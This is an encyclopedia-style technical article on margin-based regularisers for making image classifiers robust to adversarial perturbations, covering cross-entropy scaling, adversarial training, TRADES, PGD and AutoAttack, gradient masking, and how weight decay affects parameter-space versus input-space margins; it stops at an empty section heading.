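# Margin-based regularisers for adversarially robust classifiers: weight decay, large-margin softmax and later methods

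## Margins, attacks and the scale problem of cross-entropy

Margin-based regularisation is a family of methods for training classifiers, mostly neural networks that sort images into classes, so that small hostile changes to an input do not change the predicted class. A classifier's decision boundary is the surface that separates inputs it assigns to different classes. The distance from an input to this boundary is a margin, and when it is small, a small change to the input can alter the prediction. A regulariser is a term that developers add to the training objective to favour some solutions over others. Before deep learning, the support vector machine, a standard classifier of the 1990s, already used the idea of a margin by finding the linear boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (Guo and Zhang, 2021) surveys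 attempts to apply this principle to deep networks, where no simple formula gives the distance and several different quantities are called "margin".

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

For an input $x$, a classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the logits, and predicts the class with the largest one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

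Each training example pairs an input with its true class $y$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Standard training uses gradient descent to minimise the average of this loss over unmodified examples. It changes the network's parameters $\theta$ in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss.

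The logit margin $m$ is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, and is positive when the prediction is correct. With two classes, cross-entropy equals $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which shrinks as $m$ grows but never reaches zero.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input $x+\delta$ that the classifier gets wrong although the perturbation $\delta$ is small, meaning that its norm is at most some bound $\epsilon$. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual L-infinity bound is 8/255, or about 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, researchers use bounds such as 0.1 or 0.3. Bounds in different norms are not interchangeable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so changing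 each one by 0.031 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.7. This is more than three times the L2 bound of 0.5 that Croce and Hein (2020) use to test CIFAR-10 models in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test inputs. Robust accuracy is accuracy on test inputs that a stated attack has perturbed within a stated bound. The two can differ greatly. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) reports that a gradient attack can reduce the accuracy of a network trained in the standard way to 0%.

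Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack and the boundary error, which is the share that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the boundary. A larger margin can reduce the boundary error, but it may also lower clean accuracy. In their toy example, inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1 and the true class alternates between consecutive intervals of length $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the labels exactly makes no clean errors, but an attacker can flip all its predictions, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, but no perturbation changes its predictions, so its robust error is only 50%.

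### Four margins

The literature measures margins in four places, and a method can enlarge one of them while another stays where it was.

The logit margin, defined above, is measured on the network's output. Margins can also be measured on the features, the vector $h$ that the network computes just before its last layer. Leaving out bias terms, the last layer multiplies $h$ by one weight vector $w_k$ per class, so that $z_k = \lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_k$, where $\theta_k$ is the angle between $h$ and $w_k$. Large-margin softmax losses require an extra angle, the angular margin, between $h$ and the weight vectors of the wrong classes. Theorists often use a parameter-space margin instead, which is the smallest logit margin in the training set divided by a power of the norm of all the network's parameters. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all parameters by $c > 0$ multiplies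 the output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$, so dividing by the $L$-th power of the norm makes this margin independent of the parameters' overall scale. The input-space margin is the norm of the smallest input perturbation $\delta$ that changes the prediction.

| Margin | Where it lies | Effect of doubling the last layer's weights and biases |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | Network output | Doubles |
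| Angular margin | Features before the last layer | None |
| Parameter-normalised margin | Output relative to the norm of all parameters | May rise or fall |
| Input-space margin | Input | None |

Robust accuracy depends only on the input-space margin, because a correct prediction survives every perturbation smaller than that margin. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, note that this margin is also the more intrinsic quantity, since it depends on the function the network computes and not on how the parameters encode it. Computing this margin exactly is NP-complete for neural networks, and even approximating it is hard, so training methods work on substitutes.

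Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, replaced cross-entropy with a loss on the differences between features of opposite classes, which provably finds the largest margin for a linear classifier. When they applied the direct analogue to a neural network, it did not produce a large margin in the input space. They attribute this to the loss not limiting how much the earlier layers stretch distances. If a tiny change in $x$ causes a large change in $h$, the features of two classes can be far apart even when the images are very close.

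### The distance to a linear boundary

For a linear classifier the input-space margin has an exact formula. Let $z_k = w_k^\top x + b_k$. The boundary between the true class $y$ and another class $j$ is the set of points where $z_y = z_j$. To reach it from $x$, a perturbation must cancel the difference between the two logits:

$$(w_y - w_j)^\top \delta = -(z_y - z_j)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left side can be no larger in size than $\lVert w_y - w_j\rVert_2\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$. The shortest perturbation points straight against $w_y - w_j$ and has length

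$$d_j = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert w_y - w_j\rVert_2}$$

With more than two classes, the margin is the smallest $d_j$ over all wrong classes. For an L-infinity bound, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $w_y - w_j$.

For example, suppose a linear classifier has two classes, no biases, and weight vectors $w_1 = (2, 1)$ and $w_2 = (-1, -3)$. The input $x = (0.6, 0.3)$, which belongs to class 1, has logits 1.5 and −1.5, so its logit margin is 3. The difference of the weight vectors is $(3, 4)$, with norm 5, so $x$ is $3/5 = 0.6$ from the decision boundary. The nearest point on the boundary is $(0.24, -0.18)$. The cross-entropy loss at $x$ is $\log(1+e^{-3})$, about 0.049.

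Doubling all the weights raises the logit margin to 6 and reduces the loss to about 0.0025, a twentieth of what it was. The norm of the weight difference also doubles, so the distance to the boundary is $6/10$, still 0.6, and all the classifier's predictions stay the same. Keeping the original weights and raising the bias of class 1 by 3 gives the same logit margin and the same loss on this example, but moves the boundary to a distance of 1.2. This bias shift is only an illustration, not a recommended method, because it brings the boundary closer to examples of class 2.

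### The scale problem

Liu and Chan (2022) base their regulariser on this property in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*. While an example is on the wrong side of the boundary, larger weights increase its loss, so training has to move the boundary. Once the example is on the right side, larger weights alone lower the loss, and they also shrink the gradient that drives further changes. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the true class's logit has size $1-p_y$, which falls from 0.047 in the example above to 0.0025 after the doubling. An example with large logits therefore contributes almost nothing to the next update, even if it is still close to the boundary.

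The boundary still moves, but slowly. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) analysed gradient descent on the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) with a linear classifier and linearly separable data. They proved that the weight vector grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps $t$, while its direction converges to that of the maximum-margin separator. The examples nearest to the boundary have the largest remaining loss, so they come to dominate the gradient, which turns the boundary away from them.

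The loss falls as $1/t$, but the gap between the current margin and the best possible one closes much more slowly, as $1/\log t$. Halving the gap therefore means squaring the number of steps. The gap left after a thousand steps takes about a million steps to halve, and about a trillion to halve again. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the $1/\log t$ rate to large constant step sizes. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018) obtained a much faster rate, $\log t/\sqrt{t}$, for linear models with an exponential loss by using aggressive step sizes to compensate for the vanishing gradients. This supports the explanation that shrinking gradients slow the boundary's convergence.

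The limit itself can also be poor. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues covers classifiers without a bias term. With a bias, gradient descent in effect treats it as one more weight, attached to a constant input, and maximises the margin in that extended space. Nar and colleagues worked out the consequence for data that lie in a flat, low-dimensional part of the input space. Let $\gamma$ be the best attainable margin, $B$ the learned bias after a fixed rescaling, and $\Delta_k$ the constant coordinate of all the data along the $k$-th direction in which they do not vary. The margin that cross-entropy reaches is then at most

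$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\gamma^2 + B^2\sum_k \Delta_k^2}}$$

If $\gamma = 1$ and the second term under the root is 99, the classifier ends up with at most a tenth of the margin it could have had. The constant directions carry no information about the class, but gradient descent puts weight on them because they can act as a bias, and an attacker can exploit that weight.

Deep networks have more ways to change the scale. In a homogeneous network such as a bias-free multilayer perceptron, the logits grow with the weights of every layer. Liu and Chan point out that in a residual network, which has shortcut connections around groups of layers, training can still enlarge the final layer's weights. For deep networks, the distance formula gives only a first-order estimate, called the effective margin, in which the input gradients of the logits replace the weight vectors. Guo and Zhang think the slow convergence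 is why ordinary training does not produce large margins in practice, but the proofs they cite on this point concern linear networks and so do not settle the matter for deep ones.

### Adversarial training and TRADES

The most common defence does not touch the weights' scale directly. Adversarial training replaces each training example with a perturbed version that raises the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

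$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big(\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} \mathrm{CE}(x+\delta,\,y)\Big)$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network on the result.

Adversarial training prevents scaling up the weights from lowering the loss, but only for examples closer to the boundary than $\epsilon$. In the linear example, the worst L2 perturbation of length $\epsilon$ lowers the logit margin by $\epsilon$ times the norm of the weight difference, here $5\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.8$, which is more than the distance of 0.6, the perturbed logit margin is −1 and the loss is 1.31. Doubling the weights raises the loss to 2.13, so training must move the boundary instead. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the perturbed logit margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47, and doubling the weights lowers the loss to 0.31. Scaling therefore still helps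 on examples farther from the boundary than $\epsilon$, which is one reason to ask whether a margin regulariser adds anything on top of adversarial training. Another reason is training time, which Zhang and colleagues put at typically more than ten times that of standard training.

The same authors proposed TRADES, a variant that separates the two parts of the robust error:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big(\mathrm{CE}(x,y) + \beta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big)$$

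KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second penalises any change in the predicted probabilities when the input is perturbed within the allowed bound, whatever the true class, and so pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The weight $\beta$ controls the trade-off between the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, an easier task, the same change lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. Later work, including the experiments in *SORA* (2026), often keeps $\beta = 6$ for CIFAR-10.

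### PGD and AutoAttack

Both the training methods and most tests of them rely on projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at the original input or at a random point within the bound and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x^t, y))\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves every coordinate by a step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and projects the result back into the allowed region ($\Pi$). The L-infinity version uses only the sign of the gradient to set each coordinate's step. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

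Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture was too optimistic, as Croce and Hein found that plain PGD's success depends heavily on its step size and on the loss it maximises. Across 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness, average robust accuracy under the best fixed-step version was 54.8% when the attack used cross-entropy and 50.5% when it used another loss.

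Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- APGD on cross-entropy, a form of PGD that starts with a large step, halves it when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- APGD on a targeted version of the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, which aims in turn at each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, also with nine target classes, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction instead of the highest loss within a bound.
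- Square Attack, a random search that changes the input, watches the scores, and uses no gradients at all.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. In its untargeted form, the loss in the second attack is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 10, 7 and 2, with the first class correct, it is −3/8, and it is still −3/8 if all the logits are a hundred times larger. AutoAttack has since become the common yardstick: *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes the RobustBench leaderboard, which used it to assess more than 120 defence models.

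### Gradient masking

A loss that ignores scale is useful because large logits can stall a gradient attack just as they stall training. If the weights in the worked example are multiplied by 50, the logit margin becomes 150 and the probability of the wrong class is about $10^{-65}$, too small for the single-precision numbers in which networks usually run. The boundary is still 0.6 away, but the computed gradient is exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and the test counts the input as robust.

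Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 model, whose input gradients were zero in almost every coordinate. Dividing the model's logits by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, made the same PGD attack far more effective.

Gradient masking is the general term for apparent robustness caused by uninformative gradients, and large logits are only one source of it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes defences with non-differentiable steps, defences that randomise the input or the network, and very deep computations in which gradients vanish or explode. Even when the gradients can be computed exactly, the loss surface may be distorted, so that following them leads to a local maximum that is not an adversarial example. Seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference relied on such effects, and the paper's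 attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

They also listed five warning signs: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, an attack with no bound on the perturbation sometimes fails, or a larger bound does not bring more success. Many later papers treated passing these checks as proof that their gradients were sound, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, constructed a defence that passes them even though its apparent robustness comes mainly from gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, which seems more useful for regularisers that reshape the loss but are not designed to mask gradients.

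Any attack gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a failed search does not show that no adversarial example exists. With PGD on cross-entropy the bound can be very loose, especially for margin methods, because they change the size of the logits, the normalisation of the features or the shape of the loss, all of which affect PGD's gradient. A higher score under PGD may therefore mean that the boundary moved or only that the gradient became less useful. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published deterministic models and found robust accuracy below the reported figure for all but one, and more than ten percentage points below it for 13. They recommend this ensemble of attacks as a minimum test for new defences, not as proof of robustness.

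## Weight decay: which margin it enlarges and which it does not

Weight decay acts directly on the scale problem. It adds a penalty on the squared L2 norm of the parameters to the training loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{CE}(x_i,y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

In gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the penalty multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. Scaling up the logits still lowers cross-entropy but also raises the penalty, so at some point only a better-placed boundary can reduce their sum. For linear classifiers, what makes a boundary better placed is known exactly and depends on the penalty strength $\lambda$.

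### Linear classifiers under a weak penalty

With two classes, a single score $s(x) = w^\top x + b$ is enough. Its sign gives the predicted class, and with labels written as $y = \pm 1$, the logit margin is $y\,s(x)$. The score equals the weight norm times the signed distance $d(x)$ from the boundary, so the loss on one example is

$$\log\big(1+e^{-\lVert w\rVert\, y\, d(x)}\big)$$

Suppose a linear boundary separates the training data. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the norm of the best $w$ grows without bound, and for large logit margins the loss is close to $e^{-\lVert w\rVert\, y\,d(x)}$. If the nearest example lies at distance $d_{\min}$, the sum of the losses is between roughly $e^{-\lVert w\rVert d_{\min}}$ and $n$ times that amount. The factor $n$ is fixed, but the ratio between the losses of two boundaries with different values of $d_{\min}$ grows exponentially with the norm.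 In the limit, the boundary with the largest $d_{\min}$ therefore has the lowest loss. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved this convergence to the maximum-margin boundary of the support vector machine.

Soudry and colleagues proved that unpenalised gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin boundary, but only as the weight norm goes to infinity. With a small positive weight-decay coefficient $\lambda$, the optimum has a finite norm and a boundary close to the maximum-margin one.

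### Linear classifiers under a strong penalty

Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, worked out the opposite limit. When the weight norm is small, $\log(1+e^{-z})$ is close to the straight line $\ln 2 - z/2$, and the average loss becomes

$$\ln 2 - \frac{\lVert w\rVert}{2}\, d_{\mathrm{adv}}, \qquad d_{\mathrm{adv}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\, d(x_i)$$

The adversarial distance $d_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the average distance from the training examples to the boundary, with distances for misclassified examples counted as negative. Every example now has the same influence on the boundary, however far away it lies.

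If the two classes have equally many examples, with means $c_+$ and $c_-$, the bias cancels out of the average:

$$d_{\mathrm{adv}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert c_+ - c_-\rVert \cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the tilting angle, the angle between $w$ and the line joining the two class means. The average distance is largest at $\theta = 0$, the orientation of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class whose mean is closer. The distance falls to zero as $\theta$ approaches 90°. Because the bias has dropped out, a very strong penalty sets the boundary's direction but not its offset. As a result, when Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines to tell 1s from 8s in MNIST, both training and test error were very high at the strongest penalty.

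A toy problem shows why a classifier would tilt at all. Tanay and Griffin take images described by only two numbers and let the data lie along a line in that plane, so that many boundaries with different tilts separate the classes equally well. To measure robustness, they reflect an image $x$ through the boundary. With a unit vector $w$ and a boundary through the origin, the mirror image is

$$x_m = x - 2\,(x\cdot w)\,w$$

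The classifier assigns the mirror image $x_m$ to the other class with the same confidence that it had in $x$. The more the boundary tilts towards the data, the closer $x_m$ is to $x$. When one noisy point is added to the training data, logistic regression or a support vector machine without a penalty tilts the boundary strongly to classify that point correctly, which leaves all the other examples close to the boundary. With a strong enough penalty, the boundary does not tilt and the noisy point stays misclassified.

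### The smallest margin against the average distance

A small example shows how much the two limits can differ. Let class 1 have nine examples at $(5, 0)$ and one at $(1, 3)$, and let class 2 be the reflection of class 1 through the origin. The maximum-margin boundary has the unit normal $(0.6, 0.8)$, and all twenty examples lie at distance 3 from it. The mean of class 1 is $(4.6, 0.3)$, so the nearest-centroid boundary is perpendicular to that vector. The tilting angle of the nearest-centroid boundary is zero by definition, and that of the maximum-margin boundary is about 49°.

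| Boundary | Smallest distance | Average distance | Robust accuracy at L2 bound 2 | Robust accuracy at L2 bound 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-margin | 3.00 | 3.00 | 100% | 0% |
| Nearest-centroid | 1.19 | 4.61 | 90% | 90% |

Neither boundary is more robust at every perturbation bound, because neither the smallest nor the average distance to the boundary determines how many examples are farther away than a given bound.

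The penalty moves the solution between these two boundaries by changing each example's influence. An example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to $1/(1+e^{\lVert w\rVert\,y\,d(x)})$. At the nearest-centroid boundary with a weight norm of 0.01, the outlier at $(1,3)$ has only 2% more influence than each of the other nine examples. With a norm of 1 it has 34 times as much, and with a norm of 3 about 86,000 times as much, so it alone determines where the boundary moves.

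The same effect appears on images. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, generated pictures of 100 by 100 pixels whose left half was noise and whose right half was black for one class and white for the other. They replaced 5% of the pictures with pure noise, so no classifier could have an expected error below 2.5%. A support vector machine with an L2 penalty had a tilting angle of about 3° and a training error of 2.2%. Without the penalty, it fitted every training picture, including the pure noise, and its boundary tilted by about 87°. By the cosine formula, the average distance to this boundary is about 5% of the largest possible, even though, of all the boundaries that fit every training picture, it lies farthest from the nearest one.

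On MNIST's 3s and 7s, the tilting angle rose from about 4° under the strongest of seven penalties to about 83° under the weakest, which cuts the average distance to roughly an eighth. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength, so some tilting improves clean accuracy. This is because the line between the class means is not the best direction for separating the digits. Tilting beyond that point only fits individual training images.

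Tilting the boundary can also leave clean accuracy almost unchanged, because a boundary that leans towards a direction in which the data vary very little may change few predictions. In an example from Tanay and Griffin, where the variance along one direction is a millionth of the variance along the other, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the classifications but reduces the typical distance to the boundary to about a sixth of what it was.

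A strong penalty protects the inputs only if the weights act directly on the pixels. Tanay and Griffin repeated the MNIST experiment after two common preprocessing steps: normalising each pixel, and whitening, which rescales the data to have the same variance in every direction. With the penalty that gave the best accuracy, test error stayed low, at 1.2% and 1.5%, but the tilting angles measured in the original pixels were about 86° and 90°. Whitening had magnified directions in which the images barely vary, so small weights on the rescaled inputs corresponded to very large weights on the pixels. After whitening, changes of the order of $10^{-18}$ were enough to alter a prediction.

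Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, trained logistic regression without a penalty to separate MNIST's 0s from its 1s, a linearly separable task on which the smallest and average margins both have exact formulas. The smallest margin kept rising during training towards that of the support vector machine. The average margin dropped sharply within the first few epochs and kept falling, even after the training error had reached zero. This is expected if the weight norm grows during training, since training longer then has much the same effect as weakening the penalty.

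Wu and Yu saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron and a convolutional network. The evidence for the two networks is weaker, because nobody can compute their distances to the decision boundary exactly. Wu and Yu estimated a lower bound on each distance by dividing the logit difference by the largest gradient norm found at random nearby points. Their MNIST results suggest that these estimates can be far from the true distances. For a convolutional network with standard training, the estimated average distance was 1.01, but a 1,000-step PGD attack with an L2 bound of 2 failed on 87.5% of the test images. If all those images were more than 2 from the boundary, the average would be at least 1.75. Either the estimate is much too low or the attack was too weak to find adversarial examples within the bound.

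Tanay and Griffin attribute strong tilting to overfitting, but Wu and Yu reject that explanation for their 0-versus-1 classifier because its test error never rose while the average margin fell. The two accounts are compatible if the boundary tilts along directions of low variance, where it can come much closer to the data without misclassifying new images. Wu and Yu do not claim that the trade-off always holds, since the same boundary can maximise both distances on a highly symmetric dataset.

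### Deep networks and the margin in parameter space

For a deep network, the score is still a slope times a distance, at least to first order:

$$s(x) = \lVert\nabla_x s(x)\rVert\; d(x)$$

Tanay and Griffin use this formula to extend their account. Weight decay shrinks the weights of every layer and therefore the slope, so correctly classified examples again contribute to the loss and push the boundary away. They describe strong weight decay as a simple form of adversarial training. It increased the perturbation needed to change a prediction in a small convolutional network on MNIST, but in their experience it helps less as models become more non-linear.

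One reason is that deep networks with the same parameter norm can have different slopes. In a linear classifier, the slope is the weight norm, so once the penalty has fixed the norm, training can raise the logit margin only by increasing the distance to the decision boundary. In a deep network, training can also raise the logit margin by making the function steeper around the data while the parameter norm stays constant.

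What weight decay does enlarge is the parameter-space margin. For a homogeneous network with a single output $f(\theta; x)$ that scales as the $L$-th power of the parameters, this normalised parameter margin is

$$\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_i\, y_i f(\theta; x_i)}{\lVert\theta\rVert_2^{\,L}}$$

Maximising $\gamma$ amounts to finding the smallest parameters that give every training example a logit margin of at least 1:

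$$\min_\theta\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \;\text{ for all } i$$

Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, connected this problem to training without a penalty. Their theorem, as Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) restate it in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, covers homogeneous ReLU networks trained on the logistic or exponential loss by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the loss ever falls low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, the loss goes to zero, the parameter norm goes to infinity, and the direction of the parameters converges to a KKT point of the problem above.

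KKT stands for Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. Here they require that

$$\theta = \sum_i \mu_i\, y_i \nabla_\theta f(\theta; x_i), \qquad \mu_i \ge 0$$

with $\mu_i = 0$ for every example whose logit margin exceeds 1. In other words, the examples with the smallest logit margin determine the parameters. A KKT point satisfies these conditions without necessarily being the best solution, even locally, so the theorem does not show that training finds the largest parameter margin.

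With explicit weight decay, the parameters instead settle at a finite norm, where the gradients of the classification loss have not vanished. The argument for weakly penalised linear classifiers also applies here, with $\lVert\theta\rVert^L\gamma$ in place of $\lVert w\rVert d_{\min}$. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the direction of the parameters at the global minimum of the penalised loss tends to one with the largest possible $\gamma$. Gradient descent may not find this minimum.

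With a larger $\lambda$, every example has some influence. Setting the gradient of the penalised logistic loss to zero gives the same sum as the KKT conditions, with

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{n\lambda}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{\,y_i f(\theta; x_i)}}$$

Every example has a non-zero weight, and these weights become more equal as the logits shrink. In a linear classifier, moving the parameters slightly away from zero lowers the loss in proportion to their norm, while the penalty grows with its square, so some non-zero parameter vector always does better than zero. In a two-layer homogeneous network, however, both the reduction in loss and the penalty grow with the square of the norm. Let $M$ be the largest average logit margin on the training set that parameters of norm 1 can produce. Since the logistic loss is never below its tangent line $\ln 2 - z/2$, the all-zero network is the best solution for any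 $\lambda$ greater than $M$. That network gives every input the same logit, so strong weight decay produces no counterpart to the nearest-centroid classifier.

### Normalisation layers

Most modern image classifiers are not homogeneous in this sense, because they contain normalisation layers. Batch normalisation, the most common type, subtracts each feature's mean over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. If the weights $w$ just before such a layer grow by a factor $c$, the features and their standard deviation both grow by $c$, and the division cancels the change. The network therefore computes the same function, and the distances from inputs to its decision boundary stay the same.

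Shrinking these weights therefore reduces the penalty without moving the boundary, but it does affect training. Because the loss depends only on the direction of $w$, halving the norm of $w$ doubles the gradient with respect to $w$. The vector being updated is also half as long, so a gradient step at the same learning rate turns it by about four times the angle. In layers followed by normalisation, weight decay thus controls the effective step size. This may well influence which solution training finds, but not through the margin described above.

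The penalty can still limit the logits through the last layer, which usually has no normalisation after it, and through the normalisation layers' scale parameters if developers include them in the decay. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) reports that Kunin and colleagues have extended the margin theorem to a wider family, the quasi-homogeneous networks. Even where such a theorem applies, it concerns the margin in parameter space, which may be very different from the margin in input space.

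### A large parameter margin with a small input-space margin

Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with two networks that fit the same data. Take $d = 100$ input dimensions and 100 training examples, each with the value 10 in a different coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Half of the examples are positive and half negative. Both networks have one hidden ReLU neuron per example, whose weight vector points at that example and whose output counts for or against the positive class:

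- The robust network uses weight vectors $2x_j/d$ and biases of −1, so each neuron is active only near its own example.
- The fragile network uses weight vectors $x_j/d$ and no biases. Each neuron's input is then exactly zero at every other example, right at the edge of activity.

Both networks give every example a logit margin of exactly 1. In the robust network, a perturbation shorter than $\sqrt{d}/2 = 5$ cannot activate any other neuron or deactivate the correct one, so it cannot change the prediction. In the fragile network, adding 0.4 to each of the 50 coordinates that belong to the opposite class activates 50 opposing neurons and moves the output from 1 to −1. This perturbation has length about 2.8, regardless of $d$. With 10,000 dimensions and as many examples, the robust network withstands any perturbation shorter than 50, while one of length 2.8 still changes the fragile network's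 prediction.

Weight decay favours the fragile network. In a ReLU network, dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and multiplying its outgoing weight by the same constant leaves the function unchanged. When each neuron is rescaled in this way to minimise its norm, the squared parameter norm for $d = 100$ is about 204 for the robust network and 20 for the fragile one. The fragile network's normalised parameter margin is therefore about ten times larger. Most of the difference comes from the biases, which keep the neurons inactive away from their own examples but add to the norm without increasing the logit margin on the training set.

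The general theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks of any width. It assumes that all $m$ training inputs have length $\sqrt{d}$, that each class makes up at least a fraction $c$ of the data, and that the inputs are nearly orthogonal:

$$m \le \frac{d+1}{3\,(\max_{i\ne j} |x_i^\top x_j| + 1)}$$

Under these conditions, at every KKT point of the maximum-margin problem, a single perturbation of length at most of order $\sqrt{d/(c^2 m)}$ changes the prediction on every training example when subtracted from positive examples and added to negative ones. On the same data, some network with at least $m$ hidden neurons withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$. This is the best possible rate, since the distances between inputs are also of order $\sqrt{d}$. With $m$ proportional to $d$ and inner products that stay bounded, the perturbation that changes the predictions has constant length. With random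 inputs and $m$ of about $\sqrt{d}$, its length grows roughly as $d^{1/4}$.

The proof uses the KKT conditions, under which each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs. Vardi and colleagues first show that every training example has a logit margin of exactly 1. They then move a positive example against the direction $\sum_i y_i x_i$. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, this step does not increase the input of any neuron with a positive output weight, and it raises the input of every neuron with a negative one. Some neurons with negative output weights may be inactive at first, but the KKT conditions limit how far below zero their inputs can be. The first part of the perturbation brings all of these inputs to at least zero, and the rest lowers the network's output by at least 2, from 1 to −1 or below. The perturbation can be small because it combines many small contributions,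 one from each training example.

This perturbation depends only on the training data, so it works on every two-layer ReLU network to which gradient flow might converge on that dataset, whatever the network's width or initial weights. This is consistent with earlier observations that a single perturbation can often fool a network on many images and that one network's adversarial examples often fool others. The theorem also applies to explicit weight decay in the limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero, even if training always finds the global optimum, because a global optimum of the maximum-margin problem is itself a KKT point.

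The theorem's assumptions are far from practice. Even with perfectly orthogonal inputs, the bound on $m$ allows only 1,024 examples at the dimension of CIFAR-10 images, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which are nowhere near orthogonal. Vardi and colleagues relax the orthogonality assumption by requiring near-orthogonality only of the examples with the smallest logit margin, but nobody knows before training which examples those will be. The theorem also covers only training examples and L2 perturbations.

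Their experiments go beyond the bound on $m$. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on random points with random labels, in 100 to 1,000 dimensions and with up to $d^{1.5}$ examples. In every setting, at least 92% of the examples were within 10% of the smallest logit margin, and a single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$ changed the predictions on all of these. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. However, to get close to a KKT point, they had to keep increasing the step size until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$, far lower than in ordinary training. Neither the theorem nor these experiments show how robust a network is when training stops much earlier, or when weight decay holds it at a moderate norm.

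### Clustered data and robustness on new examples

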